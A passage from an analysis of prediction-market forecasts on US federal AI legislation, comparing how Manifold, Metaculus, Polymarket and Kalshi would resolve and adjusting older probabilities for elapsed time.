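| Federal override of state AI laws (Manifold) | 3 January 2027 | 24%, down from 38% | Spring 2026 |
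| Federal law, regulation or executive order requiring safety checks (Metaculus) | 19 January 2029 | 25%, down from 35% | October 2025 |

A single event could resolve the first three markets differently, even though their questions sound alike. An executive order that made developers report incidents would count for Manifold but not for Polymarket or Kalshi, which both require a bill. A statute with the same requirement might not count for Kalshi, whose rules call for limits on how companies create, train, use or trade language models. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't count for any of the three because it is voluntary.

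The older forecasts also need adjusting for the time that has passed. If a law had been equally likely to pass on any day from 30 May, Polymarket's 13% would have fallen to about 2% by 5 December. A somewhat higher figure is reasonable because Congress passes many laws in its last few weeks.

The longer-range forecasts are weaker evidence. Metaculus's 25% forecast for safety checks was made before the AI incidents of 2026 and the calls for a slowdown that followed. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* stood at 50%, but only one person had traded. Metaculus forecasters gave a 72% chance that a new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the 25% they gave for safety checks of any kind by a year later, unless they expected a law that restricted open models without requiring anyone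 to test them.
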